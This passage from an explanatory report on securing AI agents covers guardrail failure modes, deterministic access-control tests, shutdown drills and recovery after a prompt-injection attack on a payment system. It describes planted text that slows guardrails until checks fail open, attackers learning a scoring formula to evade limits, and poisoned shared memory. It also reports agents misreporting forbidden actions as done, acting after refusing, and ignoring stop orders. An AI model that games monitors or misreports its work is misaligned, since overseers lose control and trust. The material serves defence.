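After matching the runs by task, Ma and colleagues estimate that guidance increased DeepSeek Flash's rate by 22.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 36.1. Their estimate for GPT-4o mini is 30.6 points, but its interval reaches zero. Qwen Plus improved less. In one task that combined data from several tables, blocking prevented an unsafe query but left the task unfinished. An agent with guidance instead repeated the validation in another way and ran the query on a restricted, read-only view.

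Validating whole plans, the most elaborate part of ARGUS, contributed little to these gains. It approved only 23 plans in the experiment, and agents carried out 21 of them. A company could therefore start with the check at execution and a short message naming the missing protection, then add plan validation later if necessary. Like the gateway's other replies to agents, the message should not reveal thresholds.

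The experiments also used small tasks in a test environment, and several of the models were old by November 2026, such as GPT-4o mini from 2024. Newer models may drop protections less often, but the differences between models suggest that a company should test the ones it uses. The study shows what agents do when a protective service fails, but not how easily a real attacker could make one fail at the right moment.

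ARGUS protects only the actions engineers have registered and enforces only the obligations someone has written down. The files and permissions must also stay unchanged between the final check and the action. Ma and colleagues do not claim to guarantee this for transactions that span several systems. At the invoice company, the payment gateway could lock the supplier's record while it checks and sends each payment.

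### Attacks on the check itself

Some checks are easier to disable than others. An LLM guardrail is a second model that reads an agent's proposed action and its context, writes an analysis, and allows or blocks the action. *From Shield to Target* showed that text planted in material the agent reads can make a guardrail write far longer analyses than necessary. In standalone tests, the guardrails produced 13 to 63 times as many tokens. In a test with several cooperating agents, one check took about 12 minutes.

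Few systems can wait that long, so designers set a time limit and choose what happens when it expires. The researchers tried both options with a web-shopping agent and a 30-second limit. The agent completed five of ten tasks when nobody was attacking. Under attack, when the system allowed any action whose check timed out, the agent completed six tasks, but during one purchase ten checks timed out and it submitted the order without review. When the system instead blocked any action whose check timed out, it blocked 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed three tasks. Ten tasks are too few to draw much from the difference between five and six, but the unreviewed purchase clearly shows a check failing open.

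The researchers conclude that the attacker wins whether a payment is delayed or stolen. That is true if both are equally bad, but a delay usually does far less harm than a theft.

The paper also warns that a more capable guardrail can take even longer because it follows the planted text more closely, but its own results are mixed. The same text slowed GPT-4o-mini by a factor of 27.6 and DeepSeek-R1, a model designed for longer reasoning, by 6.9.

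The payment gateway's fixed rules don't have this weakness, because comparing an amount with a limit takes the same time whatever an email contains. The company can still use an LLM guardrail for suspicious requests that break no rule, but the caps should apply whether or not the guardrail responds. The company should also run separate guardrails for the Reader and the Payments agent, because in the test with a shared guardrail, one affected agent made the others wait about two minutes and reduced the system's output by 23.3%.

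### Failing closed and the outage it causes

If a system always blocks an action when a check is missing, every fault in a check causes an outage. Planners can easily underestimate the harm from these outages when they focus on attackers and overestimate it when they focus on accidents.

Suppose the fraud check goes down for 45 minutes during the working day. The company pays about 125 invoices an hour, so failing closed delays about 94 payments. If each delay costs 20 euros in staff time and complaints, the outage costs 1,880 euros. If the gateway fails open but keeps its cap of 25,000 euros every ten minutes, a thief could take up to 125,000 euros.

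Failing closed is cheaper if the chance of a theft during the outage is more than about 1.5% (1,880/125,000). Thefts are rare, so if outages happened only by accident, the chance that one coincided with a theft might be one in a thousand. The expected loss from failing open would then be 125 euros, and an engineer might reasonably choose to fail open. But an attacker who can cause the outage will start the theft as soon as the check is down. The chance of a theft is then close to 1, and the company can't estimate it from a history of harmless outages.

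Failing closed also helps an attacker who only wants to stop the company's payments. The company can manage without them for three days, but an attacker who kept the fraud check down for a week would do real harm. The company therefore has to protect the check's availability as carefully as its accuracy. It could run the check on capacity that no agent or outsider can use up, and set a fixed limit on how many checks an email can trigger.

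It also needs a second way to meet the same obligation. While the fraud check is down, staff can approve urgent payments by hand, as in the "payments approved" mode. This is slower but keeps a protection in place. The guidance in Ma and colleagues' experiment similarly directed agents to an equivalent check. Letting small payments through unchecked would be faster, but the attacker would then keep each payment small enough to avoid review.

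The choice also doesn't have to be the same for every action. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which people can use to leave in an emergency but not to enter. The invoice company could likewise set different rules for stopping and resuming payments. A physical button in the finance office could halt payments even when the system that verifies employees' identities was down, since a mistaken halt does little harm. A request to resume payments would have to wait until that system was working again.

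## How can deterministic tests show that access controls still hold?

The invoice company now has written rules for what its payment gateway should do when the fraud check, the identity registry or another check fails. Engineers can test whether the gateway follows them by making each check fail and then requesting a payment, without needing a model. The gateway is ordinary code, so the same request in the same state should always produce the same result, whereas a model may make a dangerous request in one run and not in the next.

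### Replacing the model with a script

In the test, a short script takes the agent's place and sends the forbidden request every time. Nobody has to trick it first.

*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) used deterministic tests on a gateway for infrastructure agents. An agent receives a signed, single-use permission for one exact action, and the gateway checks every request against it. In 12 scenarios, a script played an agent that an attacker already controlled. The gateway rejected unauthorised and altered requests without using up the permission. He and Yu stress that such tests measure the gateway, not how often an attacker could fool an LLM.

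*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) also judges a control by whether it refuses the attacker's call once the agent has made it. This is the right moment to judge a control, because it is only needed once someone has steered the model.

If an access control works, the outcome shouldn't depend on which model is used. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) supports this with live models. It tested 20 combinations of a test case and a defence, running each three times on each of five models. All 15 runs of each combination had the same outcome.

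Randomness can return if a model also writes the rules. In the compaction study, a second LLM writes an access policy for each request. This has a practical benefit, since agents completed their second task in 41 of 60 sessions when each request got its own policy, compared with only 7 of 60 when the policy stayed fixed after the first request. But testing one generated policy is weak evidence about the next one. The invoice company avoids this problem because its staff write the rules by hand. If it used generated policies, it would have to save each one and test the saved copy before using it.

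### Checking the effect instead of the report

An agent's account of what happened is poor evidence. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes customer-service agents that cancel a reservation the policy says they can't cancel. The booking tool accepts any correctly formatted call, so the cancellation succeeds without an error, and the agent may confidently report that the task is done. In Yu and colleagues' tests, by contrast, some agents refused a task in writing and then attempted it.

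The test should therefore check the resource itself. For a payment, it should check the transactions at a test bank, a stand-in that accepts the same requests as the real one. For a supplier record, it should compare the stored record before and after. The gateway's log is useful but insufficient, because a payment that bypasses the gateway leaves no entry there. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* uses only the resource owner's logs to determine whether a write was authorised in 12 scripted cases.

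### How much can random runs prove?

The company could instead run its real agents 300 times on malicious emails chosen at random. If no false payment went through, it could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, because a true rate of 1% would produce 300 clean runs only about 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so lowering it to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean runs.

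The bound also applies only to emails chosen the same way as the test emails, and an attacker doesn't choose at random. An early version of the BACGUARD proxy let through an oddly written web address that might never appear in 300 ordinary requests, but an attacker would look for that kind of input.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) includes both kinds of test. In its random trials with three models, attacks succeeded 18.5% of the time without a defence and in none of 750 trials with full enforcement (95% confidence interval: 0 to 0.5%). The paper tests its cryptographic check separately and describes this as a test of correct functioning, not a statistical estimate of security. The check rejects a mismatched signature by design, so repeating the test another thousand times would add little. The check's security depends on the key staying secret and the code being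 correct.

A deterministic test shows definitively whether access controls hold for one request in one state, but its result doesn't extend to other requests or states. Random runs cover a wider range with less definite results. They are still useful for questions about the model, such as how often it will request something forbidden and how many alerts staff should expect.

### The test procedure

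The company can build its tests in seven steps:

1. Choose the critical paths, which are the routes from a request to an effect that would do serious harm if it were unauthorised.
2. List the degraded modes and the faults that could occur in each.
3. Write down the expected decision for every pair of fault and action.
4. Restore a saved starting state, select the mode and inject the fault.
5. Have the script attempt the action.
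6. Inspect the effect on the resource.
7. Repeat the whole set after every change to a policy, tool or fallback.

People should write the expected decisions before they see any results. Otherwise they may record whatever the gateway does as correct. The harness, the program that runs the tests, should also control the clock, because an account that is 29 days old today will no longer count as new tomorrow.

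The harness must also confirm that each fault happened. In Ma and colleagues' first experiment, random faults often missed the protective service, which would make a control look stronger than it is. Skipped tests can mislead in the same way. In their work, He and Yu's tests fail rather than skip if the required database or client software is missing.

### The matrix for "payments held"

Suppose the payment breaker has tripped and the system is in the "payments held" mode. The company is worried about five further faults:

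- The policy service, which tells the gateway the current mode and what each agent may do in it, goes down.
- The registry of agents' identities becomes unreachable.
- The fraud check stops responding.
- The normal form for changing supplier records returns errors.
- The gateway restarts.

Four actions must stay forbidden whatever else breaks. The Payments agent must not make a payment, the Records agent must not change bank details, and the Planner must not return the system to normal operation. A thief with a copy of the payment key must not be able to send money directly through the bank. Testing each action under each of the five faults gives 20 refusal tests.

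Five more tests, one for each fault, check that the Reader can still file an invoice. Here are seven of the 25:

| Fault | Attempted action | Expected decision | What the test inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy service down | Payments agent requests a payment of €5,000 | Refuse | No new transaction at the test bank |
| Identity registry unreachable | Records agent changes a supplier's bank details | Refuse | Stored record unchanged |
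| Record form returns errors | Records agent changes the details with the administrator's tool | Refuse | Stored record unchanged |
| Fraud check not responding | Script uses a copied payment key directly at the bank | Refuse | No new transaction at the test bank |
| Gateway restarts | Planner asks to return to normal operation | Refuse | Stored mode is still "payments held" |
| Policy service down | Reader files an invoice | Allow | Invoice appears in the queue |
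| Identity registry unreachable | Reader files an invoice | Allow | Invoice appears in the queue |

The first row tests whether the gateway fails closed. If it fails open, the test bank will show a payment. In the third row, the script switches to a more powerful tool, as some agents did in the ToolPrivBench tests.

In the last two rows, the gateway relies on an earlier authorisation that lets the Reader continue for an hour. The harness can move its clock forward by 61 minutes and check that the permission has ended.

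The other degraded modes need their own tables because they permit different actions. In "mail by hand", where the Reader is off, the permitted action could be the Records agent looking up a supplier.

### Making sure a test can fail

A gateway that refused everything would pass all 20 refusal tests, so the five tests with the Reader check for this failure. The risk is realistic because in the random trials of *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, full enforcement stopped every attack but also blocked every legitimate privileged request from a user or a tool.

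A refusal can also happen for the wrong reason. If the script contains a wrong account number, the gateway will reject the payment even if its access controls are broken. The company should therefore send the same payment in normal operation and confirm that it goes through. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* uses a similar safeguard. It tests three systems, each with four authorised and four unauthorised actions that start from an identical state, so the difference in outcome must come from whether the action was authorised.

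Some refusals are too strict even though they follow the written rule. The same paper tests a policy that ties each approval to the exact version of a whole record. When someone changed a field the agent had never read, the approval lapsed, which caused three or four refusals for each of the five models. At the invoice company, a supplier's phone number might change after staff had approved a payment. Writing the test's expected decision in advance forces someone to decide whether that approval should still hold.

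Engineers can check whether the tests catch errors by deliberately introducing errors into the rules, a method known as mutation testing. If they change the daily limit on payments to new accounts from 25,000 to 250,000 euros and rerun the 25 tests, all 25 will still pass, because "payments held" forbids every payment and the limit is never applied. This shows that the company needs another test, which checks the limit in normal operation. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a system of fixed rules for agents' tools, recommends combining mutation tests with tests that exercise every rule and scenarios written by independent people.

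### Two faults at once

Five faults form ten pairs, so testing the four forbidden actions under each pair adds 40 refusal tests to the first 25 tests. At ten seconds each, all 65 would take about 11 minutes, which is short enough to run them after every change.

Testing failures in pairs can reveal faults that single-failure tests miss. If the policy service goes down while the gateway is running, the gateway still has the payment hold in memory and refuses the next payment. If the gateway restarts while the policy service is working, it loses the stored mode but retrieves it from the service and again refuses the payment, so both single-failure tests pass.

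If the gateway restarts while the policy service is down, it loses its stored mode and cannot look up the current one. It may then default to "normal", a starting value a programmer may have chosen years ago, when the system had only one mode. The gateway would then resume payments in the middle of an attack. An attacker who could cause both the restart and the outage could therefore reverse the breaker without direct access to it.

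The order of the faults matters because a gateway that restarts first can get the mode before the service goes down. Each pair needs a fixed order in the 40 tests, and running both orders would double them to 80. With only five faults, the company could test all 32 combinations, including the one with no fault, in 128 refusal tests. This quickly becomes impossible for larger systems, since twenty faults have 190 pairs but more than a million combinations.

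### Sequences and simultaneous requests

A test must send a series of requests to check a control that depends on an agent's earlier actions. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes an engine that gives each agent action a risk score from 0 to 100, based partly on the agent's recent actions. By default, it refers actions that score at least 40 to a person and denies those that score at least 70. In one test, a script sent 500 transfer requests that were each acceptable on their own. A version of the engine without memory approved all 500, while the version with memory approved only two, began referring requests to a person after three actions, and denied them after 11.

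The invoice company needs a similar test in normal operation. Five payments of 5,000 euros to new accounts should go through, and the sixth should trip the breaker. Engineers should repeat the test with a gateway restart after the fifth payment, to check that restarting doesn't reset the total.

Tests should also vary the requests slightly. When Fernandez repeated one borderline request ten times, the engine referred three to a person, denied three and blocked the last four. When each request named a slightly different account, the engine referred all ten to a person and denied none. Testing only identical requests would have made this control look stronger than it was.

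Simultaneous requests are harder to test because their timing varies. In tests by He and Yu, groups of 32 or 128 clients competed for single-use permissions. The clients made 6,560 attempts to claim 82 permissions, and exactly 82 attempts succeeded. The number of successes should be the same every time, even though nobody can predict which client will succeed.

For the payment gateway, a script could set the day's total at 20,000 euros and send 32 simultaneous requests for 5,000 euros each. Exactly one should succeed. Because a faulty gateway might pass by lucky timing, the harness should also force the dangerous order by pausing one request between the check and the update while it sends another. The same method can test a revocation that arrives after the gateway has checked a permission but before it sends the payment.

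### The 448 scripted cases

Ma and colleagues provide the closest published example of such a matrix. After their experiments with live models, they tested ARGUS, their enforcement software, with 448 scripted cases. The cases covered file changes, uploads, database queries and payments. Each of these four domains had four fixtures, or prepared starting situations, and the researchers tested each fixture under 14 conditions on two implementations (4 × 4 × 14 × 2 = 448).

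In every case, a protective service first returned an incomplete response, and a script then carried out the remaining steps. One implementation, Static, relied on the authority granted at the start of the session, while the other, Live, looked up the current authority before each sensitive action.

| Conditions | Static passed | Live passed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven existing conditions, such as forged evidence, a changed resource or a replayed approval | 112 of 112 | 112 of 112 |
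| Seven changes in authority, such as revocation, expiry or an unavailable authorisation service | 0 of 112 | 112 of 112 |

Static refused none of the 112 requests that relied on outdated authority because it had no code for checking current authority. Live added that check and refused all 112, which confirms that the check worked in every domain. Since one missing check caused all of Static's failures, these figures aren't estimates of how often attacks succeed.

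The first row of results is more useful to a company designing its own tests, because the two implementations behaved the same on those seven conditions. A team that tested only those conditions would have approved the flawed implementation. One of the later conditions, an unavailable authorisation service, closely resembles the invoice company's first test, and Static let the action through in all 16 cases of that condition.

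The researchers also checked that enforcement didn't block legitimate recovery. Recovery succeeded in all 16 Live cases where the authority was still valid, and in another 16 after the software refreshed out-of-date evidence. In the payment domain, changing a fee from 20 to 21 cancelled the earlier approval even though 21 was within the limit. The researchers checked actual effects throughout and found none from a rejected action. However, they used a local payment ledger and didn't test how quickly a revocation would reach many machines in a large system.

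### Checking every state of a model

Engineers can cover far more combinations by testing a simplified description of the system. In model checking, a program starts from the initial state, follows every possible event, and checks a set of rules in each state it reaches.

A small description of the payment gateway might include four modes, five faults that are each present or absent, and six daily totals from 0 to 25,000 euros in steps of 5,000. That gives 4 × 2⁵ × 6 = 768 states. A model checker could check every state, and every order in which the faults might occur, against a rule such as "no payment leaves while payments are held".

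Fernandez used this method on the Agent Control Protocol. The checker tested 11 rules that must hold in every state and four properties about how the system changes over time. It generated about 5.7 million states for one agent. For two agents, it tested the 11 rules on about 4.3 billion distinct states, which took 10.5 hours. It found no violations in either run.

This is strong evidence about the description, but a programmer could still write code that departs from it. To check code against the description, Fernandez supplies 73 signed test vectors, which are fixed inputs with known correct results. An implementation should accept 22 of them and reject the other 51. Five longer sequences test how earlier events affect later results, and the reference software passed them all. Fernandez created the protocol, the description and the tests, so a mistaken assumption could appear in all three.

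A check that finds no violations also covers only the rules someone thought to write. In the model-checked version of the scoring rules, an agent's frequent harmless work on one task raised its risk score on an unrelated one, so the engine denied legitimate requests. A later version keeps separate counts for each combination of agent, action and resource.

Fernandez also warns about "deviation collapse", in which the engine works correctly but receives no requests that it would refuse. In one experiment, the rate at which requests activated the engine's limits fell from 0.70 to zero because earlier filtering had removed the risky ones. In another, the rate was also zero because an attacker who knew the scoring formula kept every request acceptable. A drop in refusals can therefore mean that the system is safe or that an attacker has learned to avoid its limits.

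The invoice company has a similar weakness, because even a correct gateway gives no protection if it doesn't receive accurate risk signals. Suppose the feed that supplies the age of each bank account breaks and reports every account as 400 days old. The gateway would then never apply its limit on new accounts.

Fernandez suggests watching for a falling activation rate and sending the engine hypothetical risky requests to confirm that it would still refuse them. In a simulation with five batches of requests, the monitor raised an alert at the second batch, three batches before the rate reached zero. But hypothetical requests sent straight to the engine would not reveal the broken feed. To detect that, the company would have to add a test supplier through the ordinary record system and check that the gateway treats its account as new.

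### What a pass cannot show

A test covers only the routes someone has listed. He and Yu say a company must find every route to a protected resource, including direct connections, remote sessions, administrators' programs and credentials that one process inherits from another. Their own bypass experiment covered three routes. The invoice company could begin by asking the bank for every credential that has made a payment in the past year. If one of them belongs to a program that nobody listed, all 65 tests could pass while that program could still pay anyone.

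A policy can also be wrong. He and Yu deliberately gave their gateway a permissive policy, and the gateway followed it correctly and authorised a harmful action. *ToolGuardian* notes that "determinism is not the same as correctness". If the company meant to treat accounts as new for 30 days but wrote "3 days" in both the policy and the expected results, the tests would pass every time. Someone from the finance department should therefore review the expected results, since an engineer may not notice that a rule makes no business sense.

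He and Yu identify five moments when a crash could leave it unclear whether the gateway had completed an action, such as after it contacted the target but before it received a reply. They worked these out from the code but did not test them by injecting crashes. The invoice company should test the equivalent moments for payments, because after a crash the gateway might repeat a payment that had already gone through.

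Finally, the test system may differ from the real one. He and Yu used a stand-in target and ran everything on one workstation. At the invoice company, the production gateway might cache permissions for ten minutes while the test gateway looks them up on every request. A revocation test would then pass even though the production gateway could accept a revoked permission for up to ten minutes. The company can reduce this risk by running the same software and settings in both places, and by repeating a few tests in production with one-cent payments to an account it owns.

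### Stand-down drills

A stand-down drill tests the working system together with the people who operate it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes it as a check that an agent told to stop can no longer access systems and has stopped all activity. Citing the Hugging Face incident, the article recommends that organisations test agents as a team. It also recommends giving agents no system access until their operators are sure the agents will obey an order to stop. But a compromised agent may ignore the order, so the drill should pass only if the agent has lost its access.

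Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes a more detailed test. Staff ask a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a queued account update and a queued message to a supplier, and withdraw its permission halfway through. They then check independently that the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, any delegated tasks have ended, and the logs recorded what happened. Tsipursky suggests that an outside evaluator could confirm the result, which would be most useful where a service provider reports on its own shutdown.

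Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* likewise warns that connected services can still be processing instructions when a dashboard shows no activity. All three articles are opinion pieces, and none reports the results of a drill. Their advice nevertheless follows from how queues, credentials and delegated tasks work.

At the invoice company, staff could have the Planner queue 60 one-cent payments to an account the company owns. The payments would go out at 20 a minute, and after one minute the employee on duty would revoke the Payments agent's access. If the revocation takes effect immediately, the bank will show 20 payments and 40 will remain in the queue. If it takes another 30 seconds, the bank will show 30. The drill therefore tests whether the revocation works and measures how long it takes.

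Before the drill, the agent should open a connection to the gateway and delegate a task to another agent, since either could remain active after a careless revocation. Staff should also schedule a payment for the following day. Afterwards, they should try to restart the agent, use its old key from another computer, and ask the other three agents to finish its work.

Unlike the scripted tests, a drill's results vary because live agents and tired employees don't always behave the same way. It also interrupts real work, so the company can't repeat it after every small change. But it can reveal problems that scripted tests would miss, such as a night-shift employee who lacks the authority to revoke a key. Staff should keep watching the account until every scheduled job has had time to run. If the next day's payment arrives, an instruction remained active after the agent was stopped.

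## When is it safe to restore normal operation?

A successful trial request, like the one a half-open breaker sends, can show that a service has recovered from an outage, but not that an attacker has gone. After an attack, staff therefore need evidence of both the system's health (its agents do their work) and its integrity (no attacker has altered the agents' code, settings, memory or permissions).

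### Why good behaviour is weak evidence

Suppose staff at the invoice company think there is a 30% chance that the problem is continuing, and three trial payments then go through properly. If the problem was an outage in which the bank rejected 90% of requests, the chance of three successes during the outage would be 0.1³, or 0.1%. The chance that the outage is continuing therefore falls from 30% to about 0.04%.

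If the trouble was an attack, the attacker may be waiting. If an attacker who still had access would leave the trial payments alone 95% of the time, a clean trial lowers the chance that the attacker still has access only from 30% to (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7), or about 29%. More trial payments barely help, because an attacker patient enough to ignore three can probably ignore 300. The attacker may also have left behind a second key, a scheduled job or a note in shared memory that takes effect at the end of the month.

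### What the official guidance covers

The general US framework for cybersecurity incidents is NIST's Special Publication 800-61. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, traces it from 2004 to its third revision in 2025. The original helped organisations set up an incident-response team, while the latest revision treats incident response as part of their whole cybersecurity strategy.

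NIST is still working out how to adapt 800-61 to AI. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) separates attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection, from harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction. NIST is considering covering the first category in one part of an updated 800-61 and possibly the second in another, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

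On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. According to *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a lawyers' summary in the National Law Review, the practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision, though companies that deploy such agents may use them too. They cover incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. They don't cover actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model, because the agencies count those as instructed.

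The invoice company is therefore not the main audience, and its attack falls outside the agencies' definition of an incident. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, criticises this exclusion. It also objects that the agencies' monitoring list omits the identities and access tokens that deployed agents use to act. That is a serious gap for a company whose greatest risk is a stolen payment key.

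The advice on recovery is still useful, because a damaged system needs the same repairs whoever caused the damage. Before agents resume work, the agencies want operators to:

- rebuild models, code and tool settings from verified copies;
- patch or report any vulnerability the agent exploited;
- confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms work;
- check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it;
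- record the decision to resume and the risk that remains.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should resume normal operation only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. The agencies let each organisation decide what level is acceptable. For models still in training, they add that recovery should not reinforce the bad behaviour or make it harder to detect later. The agencies' technical checks are stronger evidence that it is safe to resume than a few instances of good behaviour, because staff can carry out the checks without trusting the agent.

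### The order of work

Suppose a malicious email on Monday morning leads the Planner to write a false note in shared memory. The note says that several suppliers have changed banks and that nobody needs to confirm the changes, so the Records agent updates the suppliers' bank details. By Wednesday evening, the company has sent three payments of 5,000 euros each to the attacker's accounts. It sends five more on Thursday morning before a sixth request that day trips the payment breaker and the system moves to "payments held". By then, the company has lost 40,000 euros.

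| Step | Finished when |
|---|---|
| 1. Preserve evidence | Copies of the logs, memory, messages and settings are in storage that no agent can change |
| 2. Confirm the cut | Blocked agents and old keys fail from every place staff try them, and the bank shows no unexplained payments |
| 3. Find the entry point | Staff can trace the false payments back to the email that started them |
| 4. Replace credentials | Every key the attacker could have reached has a replacement, and the old one no longer works |
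| 5. Restore memory and configuration | The system runs only on copies from before the attack or on later entries that staff have checked |
| 6. Reverse or compensate for harmful actions | Staff have confirmed, reversed or recorded as a loss every action since Monday morning |
| 7. Return authority | Each step up has lasted its planned time without an unexplained event |

Staff should collect evidence before rebuilding the system, because rebuilding would destroy it and the breaker has already stopped the payments. If money were still leaving, they should stop it immediately, even if that destroyed some evidence. They should also revoke a stolen key as soon as they learn of the theft, but issue its replacement only after finding out how the attacker got in. Otherwise, an attacker who still has access to the machine that stores the keys can copy the new one.

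### Tracing the attack

Investigators need records that an ordinary security team might not collect. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* lists the prompts and context an agent received, its tools, actions and configuration, who delegated authority to it, and where its outputs went. Saved prompts are especially important because staff may be unable to reproduce the incident. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, reporting on a May NIST workshop, notes that an AI system can produce different outputs under similar conditions.

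The three agencies recommend that people verify the key facts about what happened and that models from a different family cross-check them. Asking the agent what happened does not replace these checks.

The records also have to go back far enough. In one case that TechRadar cites, an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and nobody detected it for 72 days. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have no record of how such an incident began.

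An entry point can stay open even after staff find it. They can delete Monday's email, but another with different wording could arrive tomorrow. The company could have the Reader return only a fixed form, as suggested earlier. It should also restore only as much authority as it could tolerate an attacker misusing again.

Staff need a complete list of the credentials to replace them all. Saul (2026), who manages AWS's customer incident response team, advises companies to make this list before an incident and to include service accounts, keys, trust relationships between services, and tokens that let one agent act for another. Without the list, the company might replace the payment key but miss a token that the Planner had passed to another agent.

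### Cleaning the shared memory

Suppose the agents wrote 600 notes between Monday morning and Thursday morning. Restoring Monday's copy of the memory would remove the false note, but it would also remove the records of three days of legitimate work. The agents could then treat about 3,000 paid invoices as unpaid and try to pay them again, for a total of 3 million euros at an average of 1,000 euros each. The idempotency key described earlier would not prevent a duplicate payment if the Planner created a new request with a new number. Staff would have to check every invoice against the bank's list of payments before the Planner could queue anything.

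Deleting only the false note would leave behind any notes based on it. The Planner may have read the false note on Tuesday and written a new one, which another agent read on Wednesday. The later notes might not mention the supplier's bank, so searching for the original wording would miss them.

To find them, staff need to know where each note came from (its provenance). The software that stores the notes can record who wrote each one, when, from which outside source, and what else the author had read during that task. Suppose these records show that the Planner wrote 12 notes after reading the false one, and that other agents wrote 40 more after reading at least one of those 12. Staff then have 53 suspect notes to remove or check, including the false one, and the other 547 can stay.

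An agent can read a note without being influenced by it, so some of the 53 will be harmless. Removing a few harmless notes does little harm. But if every agent loads the entire memory at the start of each task, every later note becomes suspect, and using the records is hardly better than a full rollback. Cleanup is easier when agents read only what a task requires.

The records must also cover supplier data and messages. If the Records agent reads the false note and changes a supplier's bank account number, and the Planner then reads that number, the false information has spread outside the memory. Staff can't reconstruct these links later unless they were recorded. As with the logs, no agent should be able to edit these records.

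The trusted copy must also be older than the false note, which may be much older than the first false payment. A backup from Wednesday night would restore the attacker's instructions.

### Payments the bank cannot recall

At the usual 50 changes a day, staff have about 150 supplier records to check. Restoring all the records from Monday's copy would also undo the genuine changes, and the company might then pay accounts that suppliers have closed. Staff should instead call each supplier, using the number in that copy because the attacker may have changed the current one. At ten minutes each, the calls would take about 25 hours.

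Suppose the bank recalls two of the eight diverted payments. The company recovers 10,000 euros and loses 30,000, and it still owes the real suppliers the full 40,000. Paying them is a compensating action, a new action that repairs some of the harm from one that nobody can undo. Staff should make these payments themselves, because an agent with a special power to correct payments would give an attacker another way to move money.

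The company can't recover stolen bank details, but it can warn the suppliers to watch their accounts. The October practices likewise include notifying parties whose systems were compromised, even if they weren't the final target. A late warning is much less useful. According to TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of this year's breaches.

Before resuming payments, the company needs to explain every payment made since Monday, because an unexplained one may be part of a second attack. It doesn't have to recover the 30,000 euros first.

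### Returning authority in steps

Before any agent regains authority, staff should rerun the refusal tests on the rebuilt system. They should also replay the incident by having a script send the recorded payment requests to a test copy of the gateway with the same dates and supplier records.

In a replay under the old rules, the first eight payments would again succeed, because the daily limit on new accounts allows them, and the ninth would trip the breaker. A company that only deleted the false note and replaced its keys would therefore still be open to the same theft. If it also adds a rule that the gateway refuses payments to a changed account until an employee has confirmed the change by telephone, all nine requests should fail.

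The system can then move up to "payments approved" and later to normal operation. For the first ten days of normal operation, the company could set the daily limit for new accounts at 5,000 euros instead of 25,000. If the attacker had found another way in, they could send at most 50,000 euros to new accounts in that time, instead of 250,000. The lower limit mainly reduces the loss if the company has restored normal operation too early, since ten days without suspicious activity wouldn't prove that the attacker had gone.

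Staff can also plant a canary, such as a fake payment key that no legitimate program uses. The October practices suggest using canaries to detect agents that have exceeded their limits. Any use of the key would be good evidence of an intruder, though an attacker who never found it would not trigger the canary.

### The cost of waiting

"Payments approved" mode requires 50 hours of review a day, which would cost 2,000 euros at 40 euros an hour. Suppose that restoring normal operation with the attacker still present would cost 100,000 euros before anyone noticed. Another day of investigation is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of this mistake by more than two percentage points (2,000/100,000). Lowering it from 10% to 5% would save an expected 5,000 euros, which justifies the extra day, but lowering it from 2% to 1% would save only 1,000.

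These probabilities are guesses, and a manager under pressure from suppliers may guess low. Before an incident, the company should therefore write down its conditions for restoring each function, and the person responsible for paying suppliers on time shouldn't decide alone. Saul similarly recommends preparing a decision tree for containment that includes the consequences of doing nothing.

The calculation also leaves out the pressure on staff, which can make a degraded mode less safe the longer it lasts. If two people tried to approve all 1,000 payments in an eight-hour day, they would have less than a minute for each instead of three. Someone might start paying urgent invoices through the bank's website, which bypasses the gateway's limits and logs. Genuine complaints about late payment would also make an attacker's fake reminder harder to spot.

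Restoring the safer payments first would relieve much of this pressure. Suppose 950 of the day's 1,000 payments go to accounts that haven't changed since the trusted copy was made. Once staff have cleaned the memory and replaced the keys, the gateway could send those payments automatically, within the usual caps, and hold the other 50 for approval. Reviewing them would take two and a half hours a day instead of 50 hours. A compromised Planner could still overpay a genuine supplier, but the company would know whom to ask for a refund.

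This option depends on knowing which records the attack did not change. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that organisations that can't establish the scope of an AI incident may suspend the whole system unnecessarily. If the invoice company had no trusted copy of its supplier records, staff would have to treat all 40,000 as suspect. Checking them by telephone, at ten minutes each, would take more than 6,600 hours.
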